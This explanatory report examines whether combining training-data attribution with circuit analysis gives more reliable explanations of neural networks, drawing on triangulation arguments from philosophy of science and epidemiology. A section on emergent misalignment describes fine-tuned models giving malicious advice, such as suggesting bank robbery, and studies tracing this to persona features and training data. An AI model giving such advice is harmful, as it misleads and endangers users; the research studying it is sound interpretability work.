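# Whether combining training-data attribution with circuit analysis gives more reliable explanations of neural networks

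## What do data-level and mechanism-level explanations each claim?

Training-data attribution and circuit analysis are two families of methods for explaining why a neural network behaves as it does. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts step by step to fit a set of examples. Training-data attribution looks for the examples that produced a behaviour, while circuit analysis looks for the parts of the trained network that carry it out. The two approaches developed in separate research communities with separate vocabularies. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han et al., 2025) argued against this division. Several groups have since used the methods together, which raises the question of whether a conclusion supported by both deserves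 more trust than a conclusion supported by just one of them.

Researchers have explained one simple behaviour of language models in both ways. A language model is a network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it tends to continue with "sat on the mat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour to a pair of attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. A head in an early layer copies some information about each token into the next position. A head in a later layer, the induction head, uses that information to find the token that followed the current one last time, and makes that token more likely as the next output. At the second "cat", it finds "sat". The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones,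 so a stored list of common phrases cannot explain it.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied the same behaviour through the training data. They found that highly repetitive texts, such as XML, LaTeX source and meaningless repeated strings, speed up the formation of induction heads, and they checked this by retraining small models.

### Attribution to training data

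Training-data attribution estimates how a model's behaviour would change if someone removed, added or reweighted particular training examples. A retraining test measures this directly by changing the data, training again and comparing the results. Every question requires another training run, so most work relies on estimates. The standard estimate is the influence function, an old statistical tool that *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought to modern machine learning.

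Suppose training has found the parameters $\theta^*$ that make the average loss over $n$ examples as small as possible, the loss being a number for how badly the model fits an example. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. At the old minimum the gradient of the average loss was zero. At the new minimum, the gradient of the average loss plus $\epsilon$ times the gradient of $z$'s own loss must be zero. If the parameters move by a small amount $\Delta$, the first of these gradients changes by roughly $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Solving for the movement gives $\Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$. The chain rule turns this movement into a change in whatever quantity $M$ one cares about, and the influence of $z$ on $M$ is

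$$\mathcal{I}_M(z) = -\,\nabla M(\theta^*)^\top \; H^{-1} \; \nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

The last factor is the training gradient. Together with the minus sign, it gives the direction in which extra weight on $z$ pushes the parameters, and it tends to be large for examples that the model fits badly. The middle factor is the inverse of the curvature. $H$ measures how steeply the loss on the whole training set climbs when the parameters move in a given direction. Multiplying by its inverse divides the push by that steepness, so the parameters move little along steep directions and far along flat ones. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points. The first factor is the gradient of the target metric $M$, the number whose change we want to explain. $M$ is often the loss on a test question, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a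 survey of interpretability research, derives the formula for a general test-time quantity. $M$ can also be a score for an internal part of the network.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, fitted to ten data points by least squares. Training returns their mean, say 5, and $M$ is $\theta$ itself. With the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$, the curvature is 1, so a point at 14 has an influence of 14 − 5 = 9. Deleting that point corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/10$, so the formula predicts that the mean will fall by 0.9. The remaining nine points have a mean of 4, so the true fall is 1. The estimate is close but not exact because the formula describes an infinitesimal change in weight, and deletion is a finite change.

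The curvature term can change whether a training example appears to help or hurt. When Koh and Liang left it out of the estimates for a classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image of a 7 appeared to help with a test image of a 7, although many of them hurt. With the term included, the estimates for a simple digit classifier closely matched the results of deleting single images and retraining. Large networks are harder to handle because training rarely stops at an exact minimum and $H$ is far too big to invert. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) estimated influence in models of up to 52 billion parameters by using a structured approximation of $H$.

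Some other estimators avoid the curvature matrix. The simplest is gradient similarity, which scores a training example by the dot product or cosine between its gradient and the gradient of the test loss. Trajectory methods such as TracIn sum these dot products, each multiplied by the learning rate, over checkpoints saved during training. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained hundreds of thousands of image classifiers on random subsets of the data, then fitted a linear model that predicts a classifier's output from the list of examples in its training subset. Each coefficient of the linear model is an attribution score. This takes a lot of computation, but the same classifiers can be used for every test image, and a later method called TRAK approximates the result with far fewer trained models.

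### Circuit analysis

A circuit is a small set of a model's internal parts and connections hypothesised to compute a particular behaviour. In circuit analysis, researchers find such a set and test the hypothesis by changing the model's internal activity while keeping its parameters fixed.

Ablation switches off part of a model, for instance by setting its activity to zero or to its average value. If the model stops continuing repeated text when its induction heads are off, the heads are necessary for that behaviour in that model. Olsson and colleagues found that ablating induction heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning, the ability to use earlier tokens to better predict later ones. For large models, their evidence was mostly correlational.

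Activation patching is more selective. Researchers run the model on two texts, say the cat sentence and a version whose last word is "dog", then copy the activity of one part from the second run into the first and let the rest of the computation proceed. The part's effect is the target metric in the normal run minus the same metric in the patched run. If patching a single head makes the probability of "sat" drop sharply, that head was carrying the relevant information. The reverse test replaces the activity of everything outside the circuit. If the behaviour persists, the circuit is sufficient for it. When there are too many parts to patch one by one, researchers also estimate patching effects from gradients, a first-order approximation much like the influence function's.

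Circuit analysis can also use units other than attention heads, such as the features found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activity as a combination of a few directions drawn from a very large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as sarcasm or requests to break the rules. Researchers usually name a feature after reading the texts that activate it most, so the name is an interpretation. To test what a feature does, they steer the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activity, $h' = h + \alpha d$, and check whether the behaviour increases when $\alpha$ is positive and decreases when it is negative.

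### Emergent misalignment

Several of the experiments relevant to combining these methods study emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, specialised dataset. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and the model began to give malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. In a control experiment described in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), they presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course and most of the broad misalignment disappeared, which means the code alone cannot be the cause.

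Fine-tuning on bad advice can also make a model misaligned. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect car-maintenance tips. When they then asked it for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. Researchers measure the effect by asking open-ended questions, having another model grade the answers, and reporting the share graded as misaligned. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, measured rates between 17% and 35% in four open models after fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice, and below 0.5% after fine-tuning on good advice from the same fields. Rates depend strongly on the choice of questions, so figures from different studies are hard to compare.

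This case also has explanations of both kinds. On the mechanism side, Wang and colleagues found an SAE feature for a "toxic persona". Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a similar result for a small group of directions already present before fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the model without fine-tuning produced misalignment at rates of up to 45.4%.

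On the data side, *Concept Influence* (2026) scores every fine-tuning example by its estimated influence on traits such as "evil". It then filters the data by that ranking and retrains the model to see whether the trait weakens or strengthens as predicted. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that some harmful examples cause much more misalignment than others, and that the most influential ones differ between models.

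### What makes an explanation reliable

In the rest of this report, an explanation is reliable to the extent that it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the data or the internal part it names. The test for attribution is retraining the model on changed data. Ilyas and colleagues build this test into their definition of a datamodel, a function that predicts the outcome of training on a given subset of the data. One can score a datamodel on subsets that were not used to fit it. The test for circuits compares the importance a method assigns to a part with the measured effect of intervening on that part.

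Reliability in this sense is a matter of degree, and it depends on the target metric and the range of changes considered. A ranking of training examples that correctly predicts the effect of deleting 1% of them may fail when a third are deleted. Similarly, a circuit that accounts for the model's behavior on short repeated strings may explain little of its behavior on a long document.

An explanation can be plausible to a reader without being faithful to the model. Barez and colleagues complain that evaluations in the field often focus on how understandable an explanation is and neglect its faithfulness, which rewards persuasive explanations over correct ones. For example, many pictures of a 7 did not help the digit classifier recognise a 7, though it is natural to suppose they would. Attribution and circuit analysis both carry this risk because they produce something a person reads (a list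 of training texts or a labelled diagram), and people easily find stories in such things.

### Two questions and the link between them

In 2017, Koh and Liang observed that most interpretability work took the model as fixed and explained its predictions in terms of the model, whereas they wanted to explain where the model came from. Training-data attribution explains how a behaviour arose, while circuit analysis explains how the model produces it now, and answering one question does not answer the other. Training on two quite different datasets might produce the same circuit, and two training runs on the same dataset might produce different circuits if they have different random starting points. The claims can also differ in scope, because a datamodel describes what a training procedure produces on average over many runs, while a circuit belongs to one particular set of parameters.

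Barez and colleagues point out that ablating an induction head in a finished model shows that the behaviour depends on the head at that moment, but not that the head's formation gave the model the ability. To test the role of formation, Olsson and colleagues had to intervene on training. They altered the architecture so that a single layer could perform the function of the two-head circuit, and one-layer models then acquired in-context learning, which they otherwise never develop. Grosse and colleagues expected influence functions to miss the formation of complex circuits, because the formula describes small changes around parameters that training has already reached.

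"Repetitive XML produced the copying behaviour" and "these two heads compute it" neither support nor contradict each other on their own. Relating them requires a linking prediction, which follows from one kind of explanation and concerns an experiment of the other kind. For example, if repetitive texts produce the copying behaviour through induction heads, a model trained without those texts should form the heads later, and researchers can check this by examining the model's internals. Chen and colleagues found this delay.

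Such predictions can also fail. Vetter and colleagues found SAE features that induce emergent misalignment under steering, then searched a million web documents for the texts that activate those features most. The search returned plausible candidates, such as stories of villains and domination. Yet fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had generated from the same content did. I think the steering result still stands, but a text that activates a feature does not necessarily train the model to use it. The documents came from a stand-in corpus because the models' real pre-training data is not public, so the failure also doesn't show where the features first came from.

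### Three ways of combining them

In a side-by-side comparison, researchers run attribution and circuit analysis separately, then use a prediction that links the two to check whether their conclusions fit. Papers on emergent misalignment already provide results that could be compared this way. Some rank training examples and others steer features, though nobody designed the two sets of papers to test each other.

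Chained use feeds the result of one method into the other. The influence function makes this easy because $M$ need not be a test loss. Chen and colleagues used an induction head's score instead, so the formula ranks training texts by their estimated effect on the head. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) works less directly on the model. It first fits a simple linear rule that predicts a model's tendency to refuse requests from a selection of SAE features, then estimates how individual fine-tuning examples shift that rule. Vetter and colleagues also start from internal parts and search for related web documents, but they rank texts by how strongly the texts activate a feature, not by their estimated influence on it. In each case, errors in the first step carry over into the second.

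The remaining option is a single formula that assigns credit to both data and parts. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) follows a model through every training update and writes its final output as the output before training minus a sum of small contributions, with a separate term for weight decay (a routine shrinking of the parameters). Each contribution belongs to one training example, one parameter and one training step. Summing over parameters and steps gives a score for each example, and summing over examples and steps gives a score for each parameter, and hence for each layer or head. The accuracy depends on how finely the contributions are computed. With 100 integration points per step, the sum reproduced all the classifications of three small networks, but with 10 points it matched a small transformer only 75% of the time.

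An exact account of one training run doesn't show what would have happened without a particular example. Every update after the missing example would have started from different parameters, which would have changed the recorded contributions of the other examples. Whether the scores predict the effect of an intervention therefore has to be tested separately. Eichin and colleagues did this for the parameter scores by deleting the lowest-scoring weights of an image classifier, and the pruned network stayed closer to the original than one pruned by a standard method. The example scores and the parameter scores are also totals of the same table, summed in different directions, so they are consistent by arithmetic and their consistency doesn't confirm either.

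## When is agreement between two methods strong evidence?

Scientists often trust a result more when several different methods lead to it. They call this triangulation, and philosophers of science usually call it robustness. The reasoning is that a flaw in any single method can produce a false result, but another method with different flaws is unlikely to produce the same one. When both methods support a conclusion, the most likely explanation is that it is true.

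The standard example is Jean Perrin's early twentieth-century case for the existence of molecules. Physicists got consistent values for Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a fixed amount of a substance, from Brownian motion, radioactive decay, X-ray diffraction and electrochemistry. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, classifies this as a no-miracles argument, because it would take a miracle for such unrelated experiments to agree if molecules did not exist. Whether the argument applies to training-data attribution and circuit analysis depends on how different the two methods' faults are and how researchers combine the methods.

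### Where the argument comes from

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out influential criteria for agreement between psychological tests. Different methods should agree when they measure the same trait (convergent validity), and measurements of different traits should agree less closely (discriminant validity). The second criterion is meant to detect bias that the methods share. If someone gets high marks for honesty, diligence and intelligence from both a questionnaire and an interviewer, both may be measuring only how likeable the person is.

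Mechanistic Validity, a 2026 online framework for judging claims about circuits, adapts this test to language models. Suppose two methods each look for the same two circuits in one model. One circuit completes "When Mary and John left, John gave a book to" with "Mary", and the other completes a span of years with a later year. The "Mary" circuit found by one method should look more like the "Mary" circuit found by the other method than like the year circuit found by the same method. If a method returns much the same attention heads for both tasks, those heads may reflect the method more than the task. Data attribution could be tested in the same way. If an estimator ranked the same few documents highest for copying, refusals and arithmetic, its agreement with a circuit-based account of copying would add little evidence for that account.

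Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, credits Campbell with doing the most to develop the idea, and extends it from measurements to models, theorems and perception. The investigator looks for what stays the same across several independent processes, works out what conditions this depends on, and explains any cases where it does not hold. Wimsatt also warns of "illusory robustness", which arises when people wrongly presume that the processes are independent.

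The most explicit rules come from epidemiology, where experiments are often impossible and every type of study has known weaknesses. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, define triangulation as combining approaches whose key sources of bias differ and appear unrelated. The approaches must address the same causal question, and the comparison must account for differences in when and for how long people were exposed to the supposed cause. Researchers should also state the main biases of each approach and, where possible, the direction in which each bias shifts the result. Ideally, some biases shift it in opposite directions, because bias is then less likely to explain why the results agree.

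One of their examples concerns blood pressure and coronary heart disease. Cohort studies follow people whose blood pressures differ, trials give some people a drug that lowers it, and genetic studies compare people who inherited variants that affect it. All three linked lower pressure to less heart disease, but the effect was largest in the genetic studies and smallest in the trials. Duration could explain this order, since the genetic studies reflected about 55 years of lower pressure, the cohorts about 13 and the trials less than five. The known biases couldn't explain it, because they would have exaggerated the effect in the cohorts and the trials.

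Lawlor and colleagues do not count running several statistical methods on one dataset as triangulation, because an unmeasured factor would distort every analysis in the same way. Even quite different designs can share a bias. To test whether LDL cholesterol causes heart disease, researchers can use a trial of statins or a study of people with variants in the gene for the enzyme that statins block. If blocking that enzyme affects the heart by some route other than LDL cholesterol, both studies will be wrong in the same direction.

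*A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* describes triangulation as mainly prospective, with researchers choosing complementary approaches in advance. Researchers did not plan the papers on emergent misalignment this way.

### A worked example

Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that an explanation has a prior probability of 0.30, and that each of two methods supports a true explanation 80% of the time and a false one 30% of the time. The explanation might be that repetitive text produces copying through induction heads.

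Bayes' theorem is easiest to use with odds. The prior odds are 0.30 to 0.70, and a positive result multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result if the explanation is true divided by its probability if the explanation is false:

$$\frac{0.30}{0.70}\times\frac{0.8}{0.3}\approx 1.14, \qquad \frac{1.14}{1+1.14}\approx 0.53.$$

One positive result therefore raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.53. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, give the condition for simply multiplying again when another method also gives a positive result. The two results must be independent once we fix whether the explanation is true. Both methods then support a true explanation with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and a false one with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so

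$$\frac{0.30\times 0.64}{0.30\times 0.64+0.70\times 0.09}=\frac{0.192}{0.255}\approx 0.75.$$

Now suppose that in half of all cases both methods give the same result because of something they share, such as a common approximation, so the second result adds no evidence. Both methods then support a true explanation with probability ½ × 0.64 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.72, and a false one with probability ½ × 0.09 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.195. The probability that the explanation is true after two positive results is 0.216 / (0.216 + 0.1365), or about 0.61. If this happened in all cases, two positive results would be no stronger evidence than one.

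| How the methods are related | Both support a true explanation | Both support a false explanation | Probability after two positive results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.75 |
| Same reading in half of cases | 0.72 | 0.195 | 0.61 |
| Same reading always | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.53 |

The loss occurs because, when the methods share half their readings, the chance that both support a false explanation more than doubles, while the chance that both support a true one rises only a little. Each method's own accuracy is the same in all three rows, so we can't judge from it how strong their agreement is as evidence. To judge that, researchers have to measure how often the methods are wrong together, using cases where the truth is known.

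Errors can also overlap less than chance would predict. If the methods' biases push in opposite directions, so that both support the same false explanation only 3% of the time, the probability after two positive results is 0.192 / (0.192 + 0.021), or about 0.90. This is why Lawlor and colleagues value opposite biases so highly. Adding methods helps only if they add new information. If two methods that share half their readings have brought the probability to 0.61, a third method that agrees with them would raise it to 0.81 if it is independent, but would leave it at 0.61 if it only repeats one of them.

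### Chains and parallel routes

In this example, each method gives direct evidence about the explanation, but when methods are chained, the conclusion depends on every step being right. If each step is right with probability 0.8 and the steps fail independently, two steps are both right with probability 0.8² = 0.64, and four are all right with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41.

Wimsatt's general formulas assume that each step or route fails with probability $p$. A chain of $m$ steps then holds with probability $(1-p)^m$. Wimsatt points out that such an argument is weaker than its weakest step, because any of the other steps might fail too. With $m$ independent routes to the same conclusion, the probability that all of them fail is $p^m$. If $p = 0.2$, four independent routes all fail only 0.16% of the time.

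Neither formula gives the probability that the conclusion is true. A conclusion can be true even if a step in the reasoning behind it fails. And $p^m$ is the probability, before anyone sees any results, that every route will fail, while the worked example starts from two positive results and includes the explanation's initial plausibility. Overlapping errors weaken the evidence from agreement between parallel tests, but they make a chain less fragile. If two steps each hold 80% of the time and always succeed or fail together, both hold 80% of the time, compared with 64% if they were independent.

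A researcher studying induction heads could combine the two methods in a chain or side by side. In a chain, the researcher finds a head by ablation and then ranks training texts by their influence on that head's score. If the head is the wrong one, the influence function still produces a ranking, which may look sensible. In a side-by-side comparison, the researcher ranks texts by their influence on the model's loss on repeated strings and locates the heads separately. The researcher then predicts that these heads will form later if the model is trained without the top-ranked texts. If the heads are the wrong ones, that prediction has a good chance of failing.

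Using two methods strengthens a conclusion when either result could have contradicted the other, but weakens it when one method depends on the other's result being correct. An independent test at the end of such a chain can restore some of the lost confidence. For example, Chen and colleagues retrained small models without the highly ranked texts, which tested the combined outcome of all their steps, regardless of how reliable each step was.

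### Faults that nobody noticed

Researchers who use different equipment or different mathematics may assume that their results are independent. Stegenga and Menon call this difference in methods ontic independence and argue that it does not guarantee the probabilistic independence that the multiplication requires.

Their historical cases show how easily people can overlook a shared step. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists reported a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it with both electron and light microscopes, after preserving the cells in several ways, and spent years trying to learn what it did. Most scientists now think it was an artefact. The methods shared a technique for preparing samples, and new ways of preserving bacteria helped change biologists' minds.

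Methods that share a step can still agree on a true conclusion. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty used six kinds of evidence, from chemical composition to the effects of enzymes, to argue that DNA is the substance that transforms one type of bacterium into another. Critics replied that every test used the same purified extract, which might have contained up to 5% protein without anyone detecting it. The critics were right that the tests weren't independent, so the agreement between them was weaker evidence than it looked, although Avery's group was right about DNA.

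Stegenga and Menon allow methods to share some assumptions, since sharing none would be impossible. A shared assumption is harmless if it is practically certain. For example, influence functions and gradient-based estimates of patching effects both use the chain rule of calculus, which is not in doubt. A shared first-order approximation is less safe because it may be inaccurate for the particular network and intervention.

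They also construct cases where two unrelated findings each support a hypothesis but together count against it. In one example, half of the suspects in a murder come from La Jolla. Of these, 60% have blond hair and 60% have type A blood, while both figures are 40% for the other suspects. A blond hair at the scene therefore raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla, and so does a drop of type A blood. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability from 0.50 to 0.33. Stegenga and Menon admit that the example is contrived, but it shows that two separate likelihood ratios are not enough. Experimenters also need to know how often the findings occur together under each hypothesis, and they rarely have this information.

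### Could repeating one method be better?

Bovens and Hartmann raise a more surprising objection in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. They imagine an instrument that is either perfectly reliable, with probability $r$, or random. If it is random, it gives a positive report with probability $a$ whatever the truth is. They ask whether two positive reports confirm a hypothesis more when they come from one instrument or from two independent ones.

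Suppose a hypothesis has a prior of 0.30 and instruments test it directly. Each instrument is reliable with probability $r = 0.2$. Otherwise it reports at random, giving a positive report with probability $a = 0.1$. A single instrument gives two positive reports with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.208 if the hypothesis is true and 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008 if it is false, so two positives raise the probability of the hypothesis to 0.92. If the two reports come from independent instruments, the probabilities are 0.28² = 0.0784 and 0.08² = 0.0064, and the hypothesis reaches only 0.84. The single instrument gives stronger support because a random instrument would seldom be positive twice in a row, so the repetition is good evidence that the instrument works. In this model, the single instrument does better whenever $(1-r)(1-a)$ is greater than one half.

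Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected to treating unreliable sources as random. If they are systematically biased instead, varied evidence regains its advantage, although Claveau found that more independence still does not always strengthen confirmation. Interpretability methods usually fit the assumption of systematic bias better. An influence function that approximates the curvature badly will give the same bad ranking every time someone runs it on the same model and data, so getting that ranking twice is no evidence that it is right.

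Bovens and Hartmann also show that when an instrument is probably unreliable and gives positive reports easily, a further positive report about a different, weak consequence of the hypothesis can lower confidence in it. By then, the most likely explanation is that the instrument reports positive for everything. A similar problem arises with the names that researchers give SAE features. If a reader can find a plausible name for almost any feature, another plausible name is poor evidence that the procedure works.

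### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, thinks independence is the wrong standard. His example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains from one species moving about in water, then saw the same motion in pollen from other plants and in inorganic powders. These experiments were almost identical, and each result made the next easier to predict, so they were far from independent. But the other pollens ruled out the unusual shape of the original grains as the cause, and the powders ruled out a vital force in living matter.

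On Schupbach's account, a new method adds support when it can distinguish the favoured explanation from a rival that earlier methods had not ruled out. We should expect a positive result if the favoured explanation is true and a negative one if the rival is true. Other differences between the methods matter little.

Suppose ablating the induction heads stops a model from copying. Setting the heads to zero may have pushed the model's activity so far outside its usual range that copying would have failed anyway. Researchers can test this by ablating other heads in the same way, or by replacing the induction heads' activity with values from an unrelated text. Both experiments are similar to the original, but they address the objection. Another objection is that the model might have first learned to copy from repetitive training text using some other part, with the induction heads taking over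 later. Ablating the finished model cannot rule this out, so researchers would need to change the training data and track both the heads and the copying behaviour during training.

This rule is more practical than requiring independence, because researchers can list the rival explanations and check which ones a proposed experiment could rule out. However, it doesn't help with explanations that nobody has thought to list. Biologists studying mesosomes, for example, had no reason to vary their preparation technique until someone suspected it.

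### When the methods disagree

Most of this literature concerns what to conclude when methods agree. Stegenga argues that in practice they usually disagree, and that the advice to gather varied evidence doesn't help then, because the variety caused the disagreement. His example is the spread of influenza. At the time, clinicians who had watched many outbreaks tended to believe that the virus spread only by contact, while mathematical models and some of the experiments suggested that it could travel through the air. Stegenga saw no principled way to weigh one against the other. He also notes that different experiments can yield results in different "languages", which can't be compared without further assumptions. Similarly, a ranked list of documents and a set of attention heads can't be compared until someone derives a prediction that links them.

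*Robust and Discordant Evidence*, a reply to Stegenga that draws on clinical research, defends robustness as an aim of inquiry when evidence conflicts. The blood-pressure example supports this view, because investigating why the three approaches gave different effect sizes showed that duration matters.

We know the error rates in the worked example, so we can calculate what a disagreement means. One positive and one negative result from independent methods lower the probability from the prior of 0.30 to 0.048 / (0.048 + 0.147), or about 0.25. The answer is the same if the methods share half their readings, because they can disagree only in the other half of cases. Shared readings make agreement less informative but don't change how informative a disagreement is, so a researcher who suspects a shared error should take a conflict between the methods more seriously than another instance of agreement.

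Explanation methods for neural networks often disagree. Much of the evidence concerns feature attribution, which scores parts of an input, such as words or pixels, by their importance to one prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six popular methods on tabular data, text and images. The methods often disagreed about which features mattered most, and practitioners consulted for the study often settled such conflicts with ad hoc rules of thumb. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared six methods on language tasks and found that in most cases none of them agreed.

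Attention weights control how much information a head takes from each position in a text, and researchers have debated whether they can serve as explanations. Earlier researchers judged these weights by how well their ranking of words correlated with rankings from other methods. Responding to this debate, Neely and colleagues concluded that such correlations do not measure the quality of an explanation. Two rankings may differ because the reference ranking is wrong or because the methods define importance differently. Matching rankings may reflect an error that both methods share, which is a real danger if both rely on the same gradients. Checking whether an explanation is correct requires a separate test, such as changing the input and observing whether the prediction changes as expected.

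### Standards for circuit claims

The Mechanistic Validity framework tries to make triangulation a formal standard for circuits. Its *Verdict Tier 4* reserves the verdict "Triangulated" for claims supported by several methods that don't share failure modes. Researchers must name at least two methods, state their assumptions, and report how much the resulting circuits overlap. They must also identify the "robust core", the parts that every method finds, and test the claim on inputs or model sizes beyond those used to discover it. The claim needs at least three testable predictions, with different methods confirming at least two of them. It loses the verdict if someone later finds that the methods shared a hidden assumption.

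Under these rules, repeating activation patching with different settings counts as replication. The framework treats the use of two forms of patching, one that substitutes average activity and one that substitutes activity from another input, in much the same way, because both assume the same causal model of what an intervention does. On Schupbach's account, the second form would count for more if the worry were that average activity is unnatural. But neither form could reveal a fault common to all patching, which is the kind of fault the framework is meant to address.

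Induction heads are the strongest candidate in the literature, according to the framework. The evidence includes their attention patterns, the weights connecting them to heads in earlier layers, their sudden appearance during training, their presence in different models and the effects of ablating them. None of this evidence links the heads to particular training examples, so the work of Chen and colleagues adds a different kind of evidence.

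The standard would need some changes to cover data attribution. The framework measures overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of parts that both methods find divided by the number that at least one finds. This works when both methods return sets of heads. But a set of heads and a list of texts have no members in common, so their overlap is always zero, even if both explanations are correct. The standard would have to replace the overlap score with predictions that link the heads to the texts.

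The framework's ranking of verdicts is also unsettled. *Verdict Tier 4* puts "Triangulated" above "Mechanistically supported", while Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* puts it below. *The Five Validity Types* also says that no published work has yet reached the top verdict, "Validated". The tiers are proposals about what should count as good evidence. Showing that claims in higher tiers are more reliable would require a record of which claims later held up.

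*Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Long, 2025) uses "triangulation" in a different sense. Long proposes testing a circuit on inputs that have the same meaning but differ in language, script or style. Ablating the circuit should weaken the behaviour in every version. Copying its activity from an input with a different meaning should shift the output in the predicted direction, while copying it from an input with the same meaning should change little. Long would also run the test on placebo circuits, such as random sets of parts, and set a pass threshold that few of them reach. A circuit that passes is less likely to depend on superficial features of one language. However, the test relies on interventions on the model's activity, so it gives little protection against a fault in those interventions, and it doesn't involve the training data.

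## Do the two methods rest on the same approximations?

Agreement between data attribution and circuit analysis is weaker evidence if the two methods tend to make the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues give a reason to expect some overlap. They compared methods that attribute a model's output to parts of its input, to its training data and to its internal components, and found the same three techniques in each group. Perturbation methods remove or change something and measure the effect. Gradient methods estimate the effect from slopes, without making the change. Linear approximations fit a weighted sum to the results of many changes and treat each weight as a score. For data and components, their classification looks like this:

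| Technique | Training data | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation, one item at a time | Leave-one-out retraining | Activation patching and its variants |
| Perturbation, Shapley values | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Perturbation, other scores from game theory | Data Banzhaf | – |
| Perturbation, learned on/off masks | – | Subnetwork pruning |
| Gradients, first-order | Gradient similarity | Attribution patching |
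| Gradients, second-order | Influence functions | – |
| Gradients, summed along a path | TracIn | Attribution path patching |
| Linear approximation | Datamodels, TRAK | COAR |

A Shapley value is the average effect of adding an item to every possible subset of the other items. COAR predicts the effect of ablating a set of components by adding up one score per component. Zhang and colleagues welcome the overlap because ideas can move from one field to another. They suggest filling the gaps, for example by trying second-order gradients on components, which Zhang and Wang (2026) have since done in *When Attribution Patching Lies*.

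Two methods in the same row do not necessarily share an error. For example, leave-one-out retraining perturbs the training set, while activation patching perturbs a trained model. The gradient methods have more in common with each other.

### The same gradient in both formulas

Attribution patching is a fast estimate of what activation patching would find. For a single prompt of 1,024 tokens, a 70-billion-parameter model has about 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. Attribution patching scores all of them after running the model on two prompts and computing gradients once. If a component's activity is $a$ on the test prompt and $a'$ on a contrasting prompt, the estimated effect of swapping one for the other is

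$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M^\top (a' - a).$$

This is the slope of the target metric multiplied by the change in activity. The influence function, from the first section, is

$$\mathcal{I}_M(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta M^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes the formula's two steps, from data to parameters and from parameters to the metric, as separate first-order approximations. Like attribution patching, the second step uses a gradient of $M$, but with respect to parameters instead of activity.

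The chain rule connects the two gradients. The weights that feed a component can affect the metric only through that component's activity, so for those weights $\nabla_\theta M = J^\top \nabla_a M$, where $J$ describes how the activity responds to the weights. The part of $z$'s influence that runs through them is therefore

$$\nabla_a M^\top \delta_z,$$

where $\delta_z$ is the predicted change in activity per unit of extra weight on $z$. If researchers use the same model, prompt and metric for both methods, they multiply the same slope by two different changes in activity. A misleading slope can then distort both scores.

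### A saturated unit

Suppose a unit outputs $\tanh(w)$, where the weight $w$ is 3 and the unit's input is fixed at 1. This unit is saturated, because tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1 and is nearly flat beyond about 2. Let the target metric be the unit's output, $\tanh(3) \approx 0.995$. Removing the signal takes the output to zero, so the true effect is 0.995. Attribution patching instead multiplies the slope at 3, $s = 1 - \tanh^2(3) \approx 0.0099$, by a distance of 3. This gives an estimate of about 0.03, or 3% of the true effect.

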